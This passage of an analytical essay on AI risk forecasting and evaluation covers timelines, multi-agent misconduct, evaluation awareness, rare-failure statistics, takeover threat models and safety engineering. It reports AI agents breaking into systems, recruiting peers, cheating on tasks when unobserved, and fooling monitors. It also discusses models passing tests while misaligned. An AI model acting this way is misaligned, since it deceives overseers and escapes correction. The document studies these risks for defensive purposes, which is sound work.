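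Two forecasting groups have recently moved their forecasts for advanced AI earlier. The AI Futures Project, known for its "AI 2027" scenario, published a "Q3.5 Timelines Update" on 10 November 2026. All its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Earlier, even the one who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028, mainly because they estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Croxton reported that Sentinel, the other group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

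Irving told Reed that he expected superintelligence in two or three years, but that it could take 10 to 20 and he hoped it would. His main uncertainty is whether models will remain much better at tasks whose answers are easy to check than at "fuzzy" tasks that need judgement and long-term planning. MIRI's statement, which predates the progress of 2026, was less definite. Its researchers would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but they would have been only moderately surprised if it took two decades.

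These dates refer to slightly different milestones, so they conflict less than they might appear to. The pace is one of the easier unknowns to observe, because a company can measure how much its own research has sped up. That evidence could come before the danger, though perhaps only shortly before, and outsiders may not see it.

### How do large groups of agents behave?

A developer who tests agents one at a time could miss how they behave in large groups. The attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence of this so far, because at least one agent justified continuing by pointing to its peers.

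A small test can mislead, as a simple model shows. Suppose each agent that starts to misbehave posts a message about it, and each other agent then has a 1% chance of joining in. In a group of ten, the first agent recruits an average of 0.09 others, so the misconduct usually stops there. In a group of 1,200, it recruits about 12, and those 12 can recruit more. Only the large group has a serious problem, even though the individual agents are the same in both, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by emergence.

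Real agents differ in what they read and how they respond, so the model is not a forecast. Groups can also prevent misconduct, since one agent can veto another's plan, as happened in the Hugging Face case. In his conversation with Reed, Irving drew a hopeful comparison with Lyndon Johnson, who as leader of the US Senate called votes when he saw that enough of his opponents had left the chamber. An equally attentive rival could have exposed the trick and got the rule changed. Irving thinks a well-designed training process could similarly set capable AI systems against each other, so that each has a reason to expose the other's cheating.

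This works only if the systems remain rivals. Copies of one model may share blind spots or cooperate easily, and Wijk and colleagues found no agent in the Hugging Face attack that tried to alert a human. Developers could learn a good deal about this before superintelligence arrives by running large groups of agents in properly isolated environments and varying the groups' size, messages and incentives. These experiments would be expensive but require no scientific breakthrough. They would still leave uncertain whether more capable agents form different kinds of groups.

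### Can people judge safety research done by AI?

Companies hope AI will help solve the alignment problem, perhaps fast enough to keep up with AI's growing abilities. There is encouraging evidence for problems that researchers can measure. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten such problems, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

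Choosing which safety research is worth doing is harder. In *TASTE*, published the same month, Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and compared the models' choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and they estimate that humans would agree 77% of the time. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of a score near 60% is

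√(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 0.05

The best model was therefore only about two standard errors above chance. In November Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models; two scored near chance and one scored below it. General progress has evidently not improved this skill much, at least as the test measures it. The human figure also shows that experts often disagree, so a low score does not always mean a bad choice.

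Optimists can reasonably argue that an automated researcher working on sycophancy in a small model needs no taste if it can try everything and keep what works, because mistakes do little harm and the result is easy to measure. The argument is much weaker for a method meant to align a superintelligence, because success on the available tests is only a proxy for what people want. The automated researcher could also have the same misalignment it is supposed to fix.

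Theoretical work may partly avoid the problem, because computers can check proofs. Irving told Reed that models could also propose conjectures and search for counterexamples, and Resolution plans to combine human mathematicians with extensive automation. But people would still have to judge whether a theorem's assumptions fit the system they were building, which was the main difficulty with the power-seeking theorems. Developers can plant errors in safety research to test in advance how well people and models catch them, but the test can't include errors that neither people nor models would understand.

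### Will the answers come too late?

In his essay, Irving argues that several of the most fundamental disagreements about AI safety won't be resolved until it is too late to change course. He concludes that people must act despite their uncertainty, and he wants them to pause AI development now. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at roughly 50%, but doesn't claim that this estimate is precise.

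The argument is strongest for carry-over beyond human level and for the capabilities that would permit irreversible harm, because the most direct evidence about both could come from a system that is already dangerous. Also, developers notice when an experiment produces a disappointingly weak model and try again, but a serious enough alignment failure might prevent them from making a second attempt.

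The argument is weaker for the other unknowns. Experiments on groups of agents and on AI-run research can begin now, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters came to agree on 2027 as the likely date for AI that replaces the best AI researchers. Irving's plans also assume that some important answers can come early. Resolution intends to use mathematics and scaled-down experiments to study problems that arise above human level. Irving thinks showing that a method fails would also be valuable, because companies could then abandon it before using it on a superintelligence.

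Before superintelligence exists, it may therefore be easier to show that a training method fails than that it works. An experiment with present models can show that a method breaks when its supervisor is weaker than the system it supervises, but a success cannot show that the method will keep working on a superintelligence. So Irving is probably right that research will not reassure everyone beforehand, but he may be too pessimistic about whether it could persuade current optimists of the danger.

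Slowing AI development would give researchers more time to study existing systems, so some answers that would otherwise come too late could come in time. But a slowdown alone would not reveal how a superintelligence behaves, and Irving acknowledges that it would mean giving up some of the benefits of stronger models.

People can also act without resolving these disputes first. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He estimates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. This calculation can be made without knowing the total risk, but it assumes that the work reduces the risk. Research that also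 made AI more capable, for instance, might increase it.

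## How much can tests and probability estimates establish?

Unlike Gowers, a company deciding whether to release a model needs some idea of the total risk. Most of its evidence comes from tests. A single failure proves that the model can fail, but a long run of passes is much harder to interpret.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often quote the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

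(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

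The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test record cannot show that. That uncertainty hardly matters if the failure is a rude answer, but if the failure could kill a great many people, even the bound in the last row is not reassuring. Nobody can run three billion careful trials of an agent that works for a day on each.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a developer writes 100 scenarios and runs each one 100 times, for a total of 10,000 trials. If the model's behaviour depends almost entirely on the scenario, these are equivalent to about 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%.

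It also assumes that the trials resemble real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to bring trials closer to real use. OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow this, deletes the old model's last answer and has the new model write another. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded predictions of how often 20 kinds of undesired behaviour would occur. Across several releases, the median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, although some errors were roughly ten times larger. The method would also have caught the one new kind of misalignment OpenAI found in the traffic it studied, in which a model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search.

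OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Users may also behave differently with a more capable model, so past conversations are an imperfect guide to how they will use it.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A single pass-or-fail trial usually can't distinguish a prompt that produces a harmful answer once in a hundred attempts from one that does so once in a million, because the model will probably pass both. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the model answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at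 least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such small probabilities to predict failures that a test has not yet produced. They call the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Most of the risk usually comes from a few prompts with unusually high values, so they forecast how the highest value grows as users send more prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. For large n, they assume

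−ln(−ln Q(n)) = a + b × ln n

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that studies the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution and fit the constants a and b to the ten highest values in the test.

In practice, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose a developer finds that the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The factor is then 2/3, and the forecast continues as follows.

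| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 15 |

A model that looks almost completely safe in a test of 1,000 prompts could therefore have a serious weakness among the first million prompts. The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the worst prompt in 1,000 had a probability of one in 20,000 instead, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from about 1.7% to 0.6%.

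To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low in about a third of cases, compared with more than two thirds for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

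They also tested for misaligned choices by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under many different instructions about its role. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when none of the tested instructions had made the misaligned answer more likely than the other, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The forecasts are useful but imprecise, and a model's choice between two written options may not reflect what it would do as an agent.

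The largest deployments in the experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for larger deployments, but they have not checked this against millions or billions of real prompts. They also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, so the method accounts for the greater number of real prompts but not for differences in kind.

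Measuring small probabilities by brute force is expensive, and Angell and colleagues found a cheaper way. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect its answers, and correct for the alteration:

estimated rate = average of [harmful × P(answer, original model) / P(answer, altered model)]

Here "harmful" is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. Suppose the altered model answers harmfully half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The original's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of about this size from 500 answers. Overall, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling requires. They also found that harmless-looking changes to the wording of a request could change the rate by several orders of magnitude,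 so a good estimate for one prompt may not hold for its paraphrases.

Like most benchmarks, both methods can measure a known unknown but do not search for unknown unknowns.

### When a model can tell a test from real use

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, could make its safety record misleading. The model might behave safely only during tests, just as a driver who slows down only for speed cameras will have an excellent record.

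In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model in each company's family did best. Claude Opus 4.6, already several releases old, scored highest. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

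Realistic tests are much harder for models to spot. GPT-5.2 labelled traditional tests as tests almost 100% of the time, but it labelled only 5.1% of the conversations in OpenAI's simulated deployments as tests, and 5.4% of real conversations.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned in 16% of samples that someone was testing its alignment, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have suspected tests less often, or only mentioned its suspicions less often. Anthropic also looks inside the network. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's finding that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that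 Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Developers need that figure most, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents from six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the agents that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was for improved their results substantially, and giving them a false purpose made the results substantially worse. A model that misunderstands a test can therefore look more dangerous than it is.

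A more worrying result comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a small experiment on Anthropic's models. Given a task that offered a tempting way to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised as a test would understate its tendency to cheat by a factor of about five.

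A model may also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested, because it assumes its actions will have no real consequences. But when AISI replayed its July incident, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person did not make it attack less often.

The effect on the upper bound is easy to calculate for the worst case. If a model recognises a fraction q of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the others count, and the bound becomes

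3 / ((1 − q) × n)

If the model recognises 99% of tests (q = 0.99), 10,000 clean trials give a bound of 3% instead of 0.03%. If it recognises every test, no number of clean trials gives a bound.

### Are tests about to stop being informative?

An OpenAI researcher warned on 14 September 2026 that AI could make the planet uninhabitable, according to *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns* (Wright, 2026). The researcher explains why in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, which starts from the familiar premises that training gives models unintended goals and that power would help models achieve them.

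It also argues that models will soon understand their circumstances so well that no experiment can make them believe they are free of human control. When researchers set traps that appear to give a model new options, the model will recognize them and behave well. Developers will also train models against measures of alignment, and the scores will rise as they do on every other benchmark. There may be "an ocean of future evidence" that models are aligned, but none of it will be trustworthy.

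A calculation shows when this would be true. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned model passes each test 99% of the time, the tests are independent, and this model passes ten in a row.

| Chance that a misaligned model passes each test | Chance that the model is misaligned, after ten passes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 28% |
| 98% | 47% |

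A test provides evidence of alignment only to the extent that aligned and misaligned models would behave differently in it. If a misaligned model has learned to pass nearly every time, even a perfect record should hardly change a developer's confidence that the model is aligned.

Models may already be partly in this position. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that awareness of being in a test has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Still, the prediction that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new goes too far. A failed test will still be informative, and so will a comparison like peralice's, which used the model's sensitivity to tests as evidence against it. Hsu and Arnesen's finding also suggests that awareness alone need not change behaviour. OpenAI's replayed conversations show that developers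 can sometimes make a test almost indistinguishable from real use.

Replaying conversations works because companies have records of real ones. No company has records of a model that had a genuine opportunity to overpower humanity, so there is nothing to replay. The statement is most convincing about this situation, which is also the most important one.

### The first critical try

Engineers usually learn from failure. Aircraft became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers changed their designs. Yudkowsky argues, in a list of reasons for pessimism on MIRI's website, that this method fails for superintelligence. Developers can learn a good deal from weaker systems whose mistakes do not kill everyone. But the first time they run an unaligned system that can kill everyone, which he calls the "first critical try", nobody will be left to learn from the result.

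He considers the problem solvable. He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he argues that they must find the simple and reliable methods in that textbook without the usual unlimited attempts, and before less careful developers catch up.

In Yudkowsky's argument, developers must train and test a system where its mistakes are survivable and then rely on it where they are not. Its behaviour could change between the two situations, because a more capable system has more options and may think about them differently. Some problems may appear only in the second situation, such as a system trying to replace its operators once it sees a way to do so. Yudkowsky also guesses that deliberate deception emerges around the middle of the sequence of alignment problems. If so, about half of them would appear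 only after systems had begun hiding problems from their developers.

He accepts that researchers could try to produce the later problems early in a laboratory. They would have to predict all the important ones, reproduce them realistically enough, and find solutions that still worked on the real problems. He doubts that anyone will manage this.

Carlsmith (2025), *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, presents a more cautious version of the problem, in two parts. Superintelligent agents might become able to disempower humanity permanently, and they might be motivated to do it once they could. He urges people to keep the two apart, because someone who finds the first far-fetched can still agree that the second would be frightening if the first were true. His version also requires safe behaviour to carry over from situations that developers can test to ones they cannot.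 The rule for clean records does not help here, because there are no relevant trials.

The usual reply is that danger rises gradually. Before any model can overpower humanity, others will be able to rob a bank or shut down a hospital, and some will try. People will study those failures and improve their methods, as they have with other technologies. The events of 2026 give this reply some support. Several models broke into real systems well before any could do irreversible harm, and when Anthropic recreated one of the incidents, newer Claude models took harmful actions less often.

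Many agents would also have to hold back for there to be no warning. If 5,000 independent misaligned agents each have a one in 1,000 chance of attempting a takeover too early, the chance of at least one doing so is over 99%. This is a reason for hope, but the agents may not be independent. If they are all copies of one model that judges its chances of success accurately, they may all wait.

Gradual danger helps only if developers learn each lesson in time and it applies to the next system. OpenAI had warnings before the attack on Hugging Face and still failed to prevent it, and faster AI research would leave less time to act on the next warning. Training away visible misconduct may remove a model's motive to misbehave, or it may leave a model that misbehaves only when it expects to succeed. Gradual progress probably makes a catastrophe on the first critical try less likely. Developers would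 still have to make a leap, though it may be much smaller.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

When tests cannot settle a question, experts fall back on arguments, and an argument can contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a simple way of allowing for this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which discusses claims that a particle accelerator could not destroy the Earth. Let A mean that the argument is sound:

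P(disaster) = P(disaster if A) × P(A) + P(disaster if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, the chance of disaster is 1%. The total is then

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

This is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the argument's own figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so making the argument's figure a thousand times smaller would barely reduce the total. Adding a second argument that shared none of the first one's possible flaws would reduce it far more. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in 10,000, and the total risk falls to about two in a million.

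To use the formula, someone has to guess how often such arguments are wrong and how likely disaster would be if they were, and people may disagree about those numbers as much as about the original question. The formula is mainly useful for exposing false precision. For example, if a company calculates that a model has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that the calculation is wrong is probably much higher than one in a billion.

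Arguments for disaster can also be wrong. MIRI's leaders estimate the risk at over 90%. Suppose the risk is 100% if their argument is sound and 20% if it is flawed. To hold their estimate, they would have to put the chance of a flaw below 12.5%, which is a lot of confidence to place in a long argument about systems that nobody has built.

### How far apart the experts are

Prominent estimates cover almost the whole range from zero to one.

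| Who | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's leaders | above 90% | human extinction, unless governments intervene forcefully and soon |
| Irving, 2026 | roughly 50% | smarter-than-human AI kills everyone |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 10–20% | AI takes over, with many or most people dead |

Christiano, who had led safety research at OpenAI, gave his estimate in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (Bove, 2023). The estimate is more than three years old and predates all the agents that broke into companies in 2026. At the low end, at least one OpenAI employee thinks dangerous superintelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity but that the odds of disaster in the next few decades are tiny.

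The estimates differ partly because they refer to different events and periods, and MIRI's assumes that governments do not act. Many warnings include no number. Wright reports that Bilal Chughtai, who left Google DeepMind in September 2026, said that AI "has the potential to kill us all". A person could say this whether they thought the chance was 2% or 80%.

Differences in wording probably don't explain most of the gap. To move from 15% to 90%, a person would need evidence about 50 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. If 99% of aligned models and 98% of misaligned models pass a test, an aligned model is only about 1.01 times as likely to pass as a misaligned one. The experts have seen much the same test results, so they probably disagree mostly about arguments, such as those about whether good behaviour will carry over to a system smarter than its trainers.

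Averaging the estimates would not help much. The result depends on the method. If the four views are 90%, 50%, 15% and 1%, their ordinary average is 39%, while the geometric mean of the odds, another standard method, gives 26%. The views are also a handful of opinions that attracted attention, not a representative sample. And nobody has a track record at predicting human extinction, whereas rain forecasters can compare thousands of forecasts with the weather.

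The estimates still show that people who know the field well consider a catastrophe a serious possibility, and that nobody has strong enough evidence to settle their disagreement about how likely it is.

### What risk modelling can add

Readers can't tell from a single probability estimate how analysts reached it. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, recommend building the estimate from its parts. Analysts first write out the steps by which a hazard could lead to harm, then estimate the likelihood and severity of each step and track how the steps depend on one another.

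Touzet and colleagues point out that most published work measures only what models can do. A high score on a hacking test indicates a source of risk, but it doesn't show who would attack whom, which defences would hold or how much damage would follow. They treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, which should estimate the likelihood and size of harm.

A path to disaster might have four steps: a model acquires a dangerous goal, evades monitoring, gains control of enough resources, and prevents people from stopping it. If experts put each step at between 10% and 50%, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four lies between 0.01% and about 6%. That range is too wide to be a useful forecast, but the estimates for each step show where the experts disagree. If they differ mostly about monitoring, they can test monitoring, which is much easier than testing whether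 a superintelligence will kill everyone.

Dependence between safeguards is easy to overlook and can greatly change the probability that they all fail. Suppose a company has three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 cases. But if half of each safeguard's failures have a common cause, such as a persuasive excuse that fools three monitors built on the same model, all three fail together about 5% of the time, or 50 times as often. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the difference, because each would still fail 10% of the time. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect such dependence.

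They also accept that much of the uncertainty will remain as long as developers train models as they do now, because nobody has a blueprint of how a trained network works. A risk model can include only the paths that somebody has thought of. A model built before AISI's test, for example, would probably have left out the possibility that agents would invent identities to put pressure on a volunteer. Analysts can add an allowance for missing paths, much like the second term in Ord and colleagues' formula, but its size is a judgement. For a system unlike any run before, the allowance could easily be larger than everything else in the model.

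## Which methods of established safety engineering carry over?

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants also have to prevent accidents that nobody has thought of. They generally look for hazards, add protection, and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Rueß and Burton warn that traditional safety engineering relies on a responsible human who can take over, a machine that behaves predictably, and a complete description of its task and surroundings. AI systems often lack all three, but some safety methods depend on them much more than others.

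### Working backwards from an accident

A fault tree starts with an accident and works backwards to its possible causes. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*, a guide from the engineers' professional society, describes two main ways to connect these causes. An OR gate means any one of several causes is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur together.

Suppose harmful code written by an agent can reach a company's live systems in two ways. Either an automated monitor and a human reviewer both miss it, or someone in a hurry skips the checks. If the monitor misses 5% of harmful changes, the reviewer independently misses 10%, and staff skip the checks 1% of the time, then

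both miss it (AND) = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%

harmful code gets through (OR) = 1 − (1 − 0.005) × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 1.5%

Skipping the checks is a single point of failure because it can cause the accident on its own. It accounts for about two thirds of the risk. Training the reviewer to miss half as much would lower the total risk to about 1.2%, while a ban on skipping the checks would lower it to 0.5%.

According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave such a low probability of mission success that the agency largely abandoned quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

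For a superintelligence, the numbers would mostly be guesses. The tree also requires people to define failure for each part, which is easy for a valve but harder for a model that does exactly what its training rewarded.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses the Mars Polar Lander and similar cases to show that a system can have an accident even though every part works as designed. The lander's software was supposed to shut off the engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, so the software shut off the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the surface.

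They recommend system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a whole department, gives commands and receives feedback about their effects. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then diagram who controls what, look for commands that would be unsafe, and work out why a controller might give them. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, applies this analysis to the lander's crash. The computer gave the unsafe command to shut off the engines because a false signal from the legs caused it to register a landing that hadn't happened.

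Suppose a research director has to decide whether a model may run experiments unattended. The loss to prevent is that people can no longer control or undo changes to the company's own software. The hazard is that the model has more freedom than the company's safeguards can cover. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists four ways a command can be unsafe, and each suggests something that could go wrong here.

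| How a command can be unsafe | In this example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives a command that safety requires | The director does not stop a run after staff find signs of tampering |
| Someone gives an unsafe command | The director lets a new model work unattended, although nobody has tested the monitor on it |
| The command comes too early or too late | The director stops the run after the model has changed the code that grades it |
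| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | Permission for one experiment remains in force for months |

The second row is probably the most instructive, because a careful director could easily make that decision. Suppose the director gets a weekly report that always shows a low number of alarms. Ten alarms could mean that the monitor caught ten out of ten harmful actions, or ten out of a thousand. The missing feedback is the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches.

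This suggests two requirements. Before any unattended run, staff should plant harmless imitations of bad behaviour and tell the director how many the monitor caught. Permission for unattended runs should also lapse whenever the company changes the model. A fault tree might have missed the problem, because the monitor, the report and the director all performed as the company expected.

### What STPA finds at an AI company

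In June 2026, weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a typical AI company, reconstructed from public documents, that uses a coding agent internally. One of the unsafe commands it identified is an order to stop the agent that comes too late, either because the company takes too long to decide or because the warning is slow to reach the right person. The documents describe a monitoring delay of 30 minutes, in which an agent that acts every ten seconds can take 180 actions.

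Carlucci and colleagues also found that the documents named someone with the authority to expand an AI system's deployment but nobody with the authority to reduce it. They acknowledge that companies may have someone with authority to reduce deployment and not say so. They also did not confirm that any of the hazards they found occur in practice. But OpenAI's response to its agents' message board soon provided an example of late and missing feedback.

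Other researchers have adapted STPA to AI in different ways. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) gives a guideline that accounts for AI systems' opacity and uncertain capabilities. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the method to a tool that uses a language model to analyse hazards. The problems it lists include the tool emailing a report before anyone has resolved known errors, and a tampered description steering the analysis. Such problems matter because Carlucci and colleagues also used a language model to propose scenarios, and they warn that this may have skewed which ones they considered.

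Leveson and Thomas report in their handbook that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. Leveson developed the theory behind STPA, so she is not a neutral judge, and none of the comparisons involved a superintelligence. She and Thomas also claim that STPA finds "unknown unknowns" early. That seems right for hazards that arise when familiar parts interact in an unfamiliar way, such as the lander's false signal, which an analyst could have found by drawing the control diagram. But such a diagram would not reveal an ability that nobody suspects a model has.

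*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether its version of STPA could be applied to superintelligence, and it does not try to solve alignment. STPA is therefore most useful for analysing the people and procedures around a model, where companies could fix many problems now without understanding the model any better.

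### How road safety engineers look for unknown hazards

A driverless car can also crash without malfunctioning, for example when low sun keeps its camera from detecting a cyclist. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers hazards caused by such limitations or by an incomplete specification. It sorts driving scenarios into four groups.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
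|---|---|---|
| Known | An empty road in daylight | Low sun behind a cyclist, once testers have noticed it |
| Unknown | A safe situation nobody has considered | A dangerous situation nobody has considered |

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains what the standard requires. Engineers make known hazardous scenarios less dangerous by changing the car or restricting where it can drive. To find unknown ones, they can vary the conditions systematically or at random. Each discovery moves a scenario from the bottom row to the top one, where engineers can address it. They also have to show statistically that the risk from the scenarios they have not found is low enough. After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer keeps collecting data in case new hazards appear or conditions change.

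Engineers can estimate how much of the unknown region remains. I. J. Good, who later predicted the intelligence explosion, published a formula for this that he credited to Alan Turing:

chance that the next trial reveals a new kind of hazard ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of trials

If testers have run 10,000 trials and seen 12 kinds of hazard exactly once, the chance of finding a new kind on the next trial is about 0.12%. If they continue to 20,000 trials and the number of kinds seen exactly once falls to four, the chance falls to about 0.02%. These estimates don't measure how serious the next hazard would be, and they are valid only if the trials resemble real use.

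AI developers can use much the same process. After Anthropic's incidents, for example, testers can include many variations of exercises that have no permitted solution. However, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that ISO 21448 assumes developers can write a complete enough specification before they release a vehicle. That assumption is already questionable for public roads, and far more so for an agent that can take on almost any task on a computer.

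The standard also excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate misuse. Unlike the road conditions that a car's camera must handle, a capable agent may search for weaknesses in whatever stands between it and its goal. It could then create a scenario that no tester imagined and that random trials might never have reached.

### Adding protection

Since no search finds every hazard, engineers also design systems to tolerate the ones they miss. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) recommends several principles from other industries, most of which can be illustrated with a bank. Redundancy means employing a second guard in case the first falls asleep. Defence in depth means adding different kinds of protection, such as a locked vault and an alarm. Least privilege means giving the cleaner a key to the corridor but not to the vault, and separation of duties means requiring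 two managers to open the vault together.

Least privilege would probably have prevented much of AISI's incident in July 2026. If a local collection of approved tools had been enough for the challenge, the agents would not have needed the internet. However, an agent with fewer permissions can usually do less useful work. Removing an agent's access to a computer also does not stop it from persuading somebody who has access, and a superintelligence might be very persuasive.

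A fail-safe design makes a system go to a safe state when something goes wrong. For example, air pressure holds the brakes off on many trains, so a broken pipe stops the train. A company could similarly give an AI agent permission to run that expires every hour unless a person renews it. If the person falls ill or a warning doesn't reach them, the agent stops.

The safe state is not always obvious, though. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis that stopped when they could not continue safely and got in the way of emergency crews. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of interference, although none definitely led to harm. Another robotaxi stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then lost track of the person and tried to pull over, dragging them along underneath. Stopping an agent halfway through a change to a hospital's software could also do harm. Developers can reduce this danger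 by having agents work in small steps that people can undo, so that stopping at any point leaves the software usable.

### When barriers fail together

Several barriers protect a system best when they fail independently, but they often have weaknesses in common.

Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected it to vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of these batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a separate system for removing smoke, but the malfunction that created the fire hazard also shut down the unit that powered that system.

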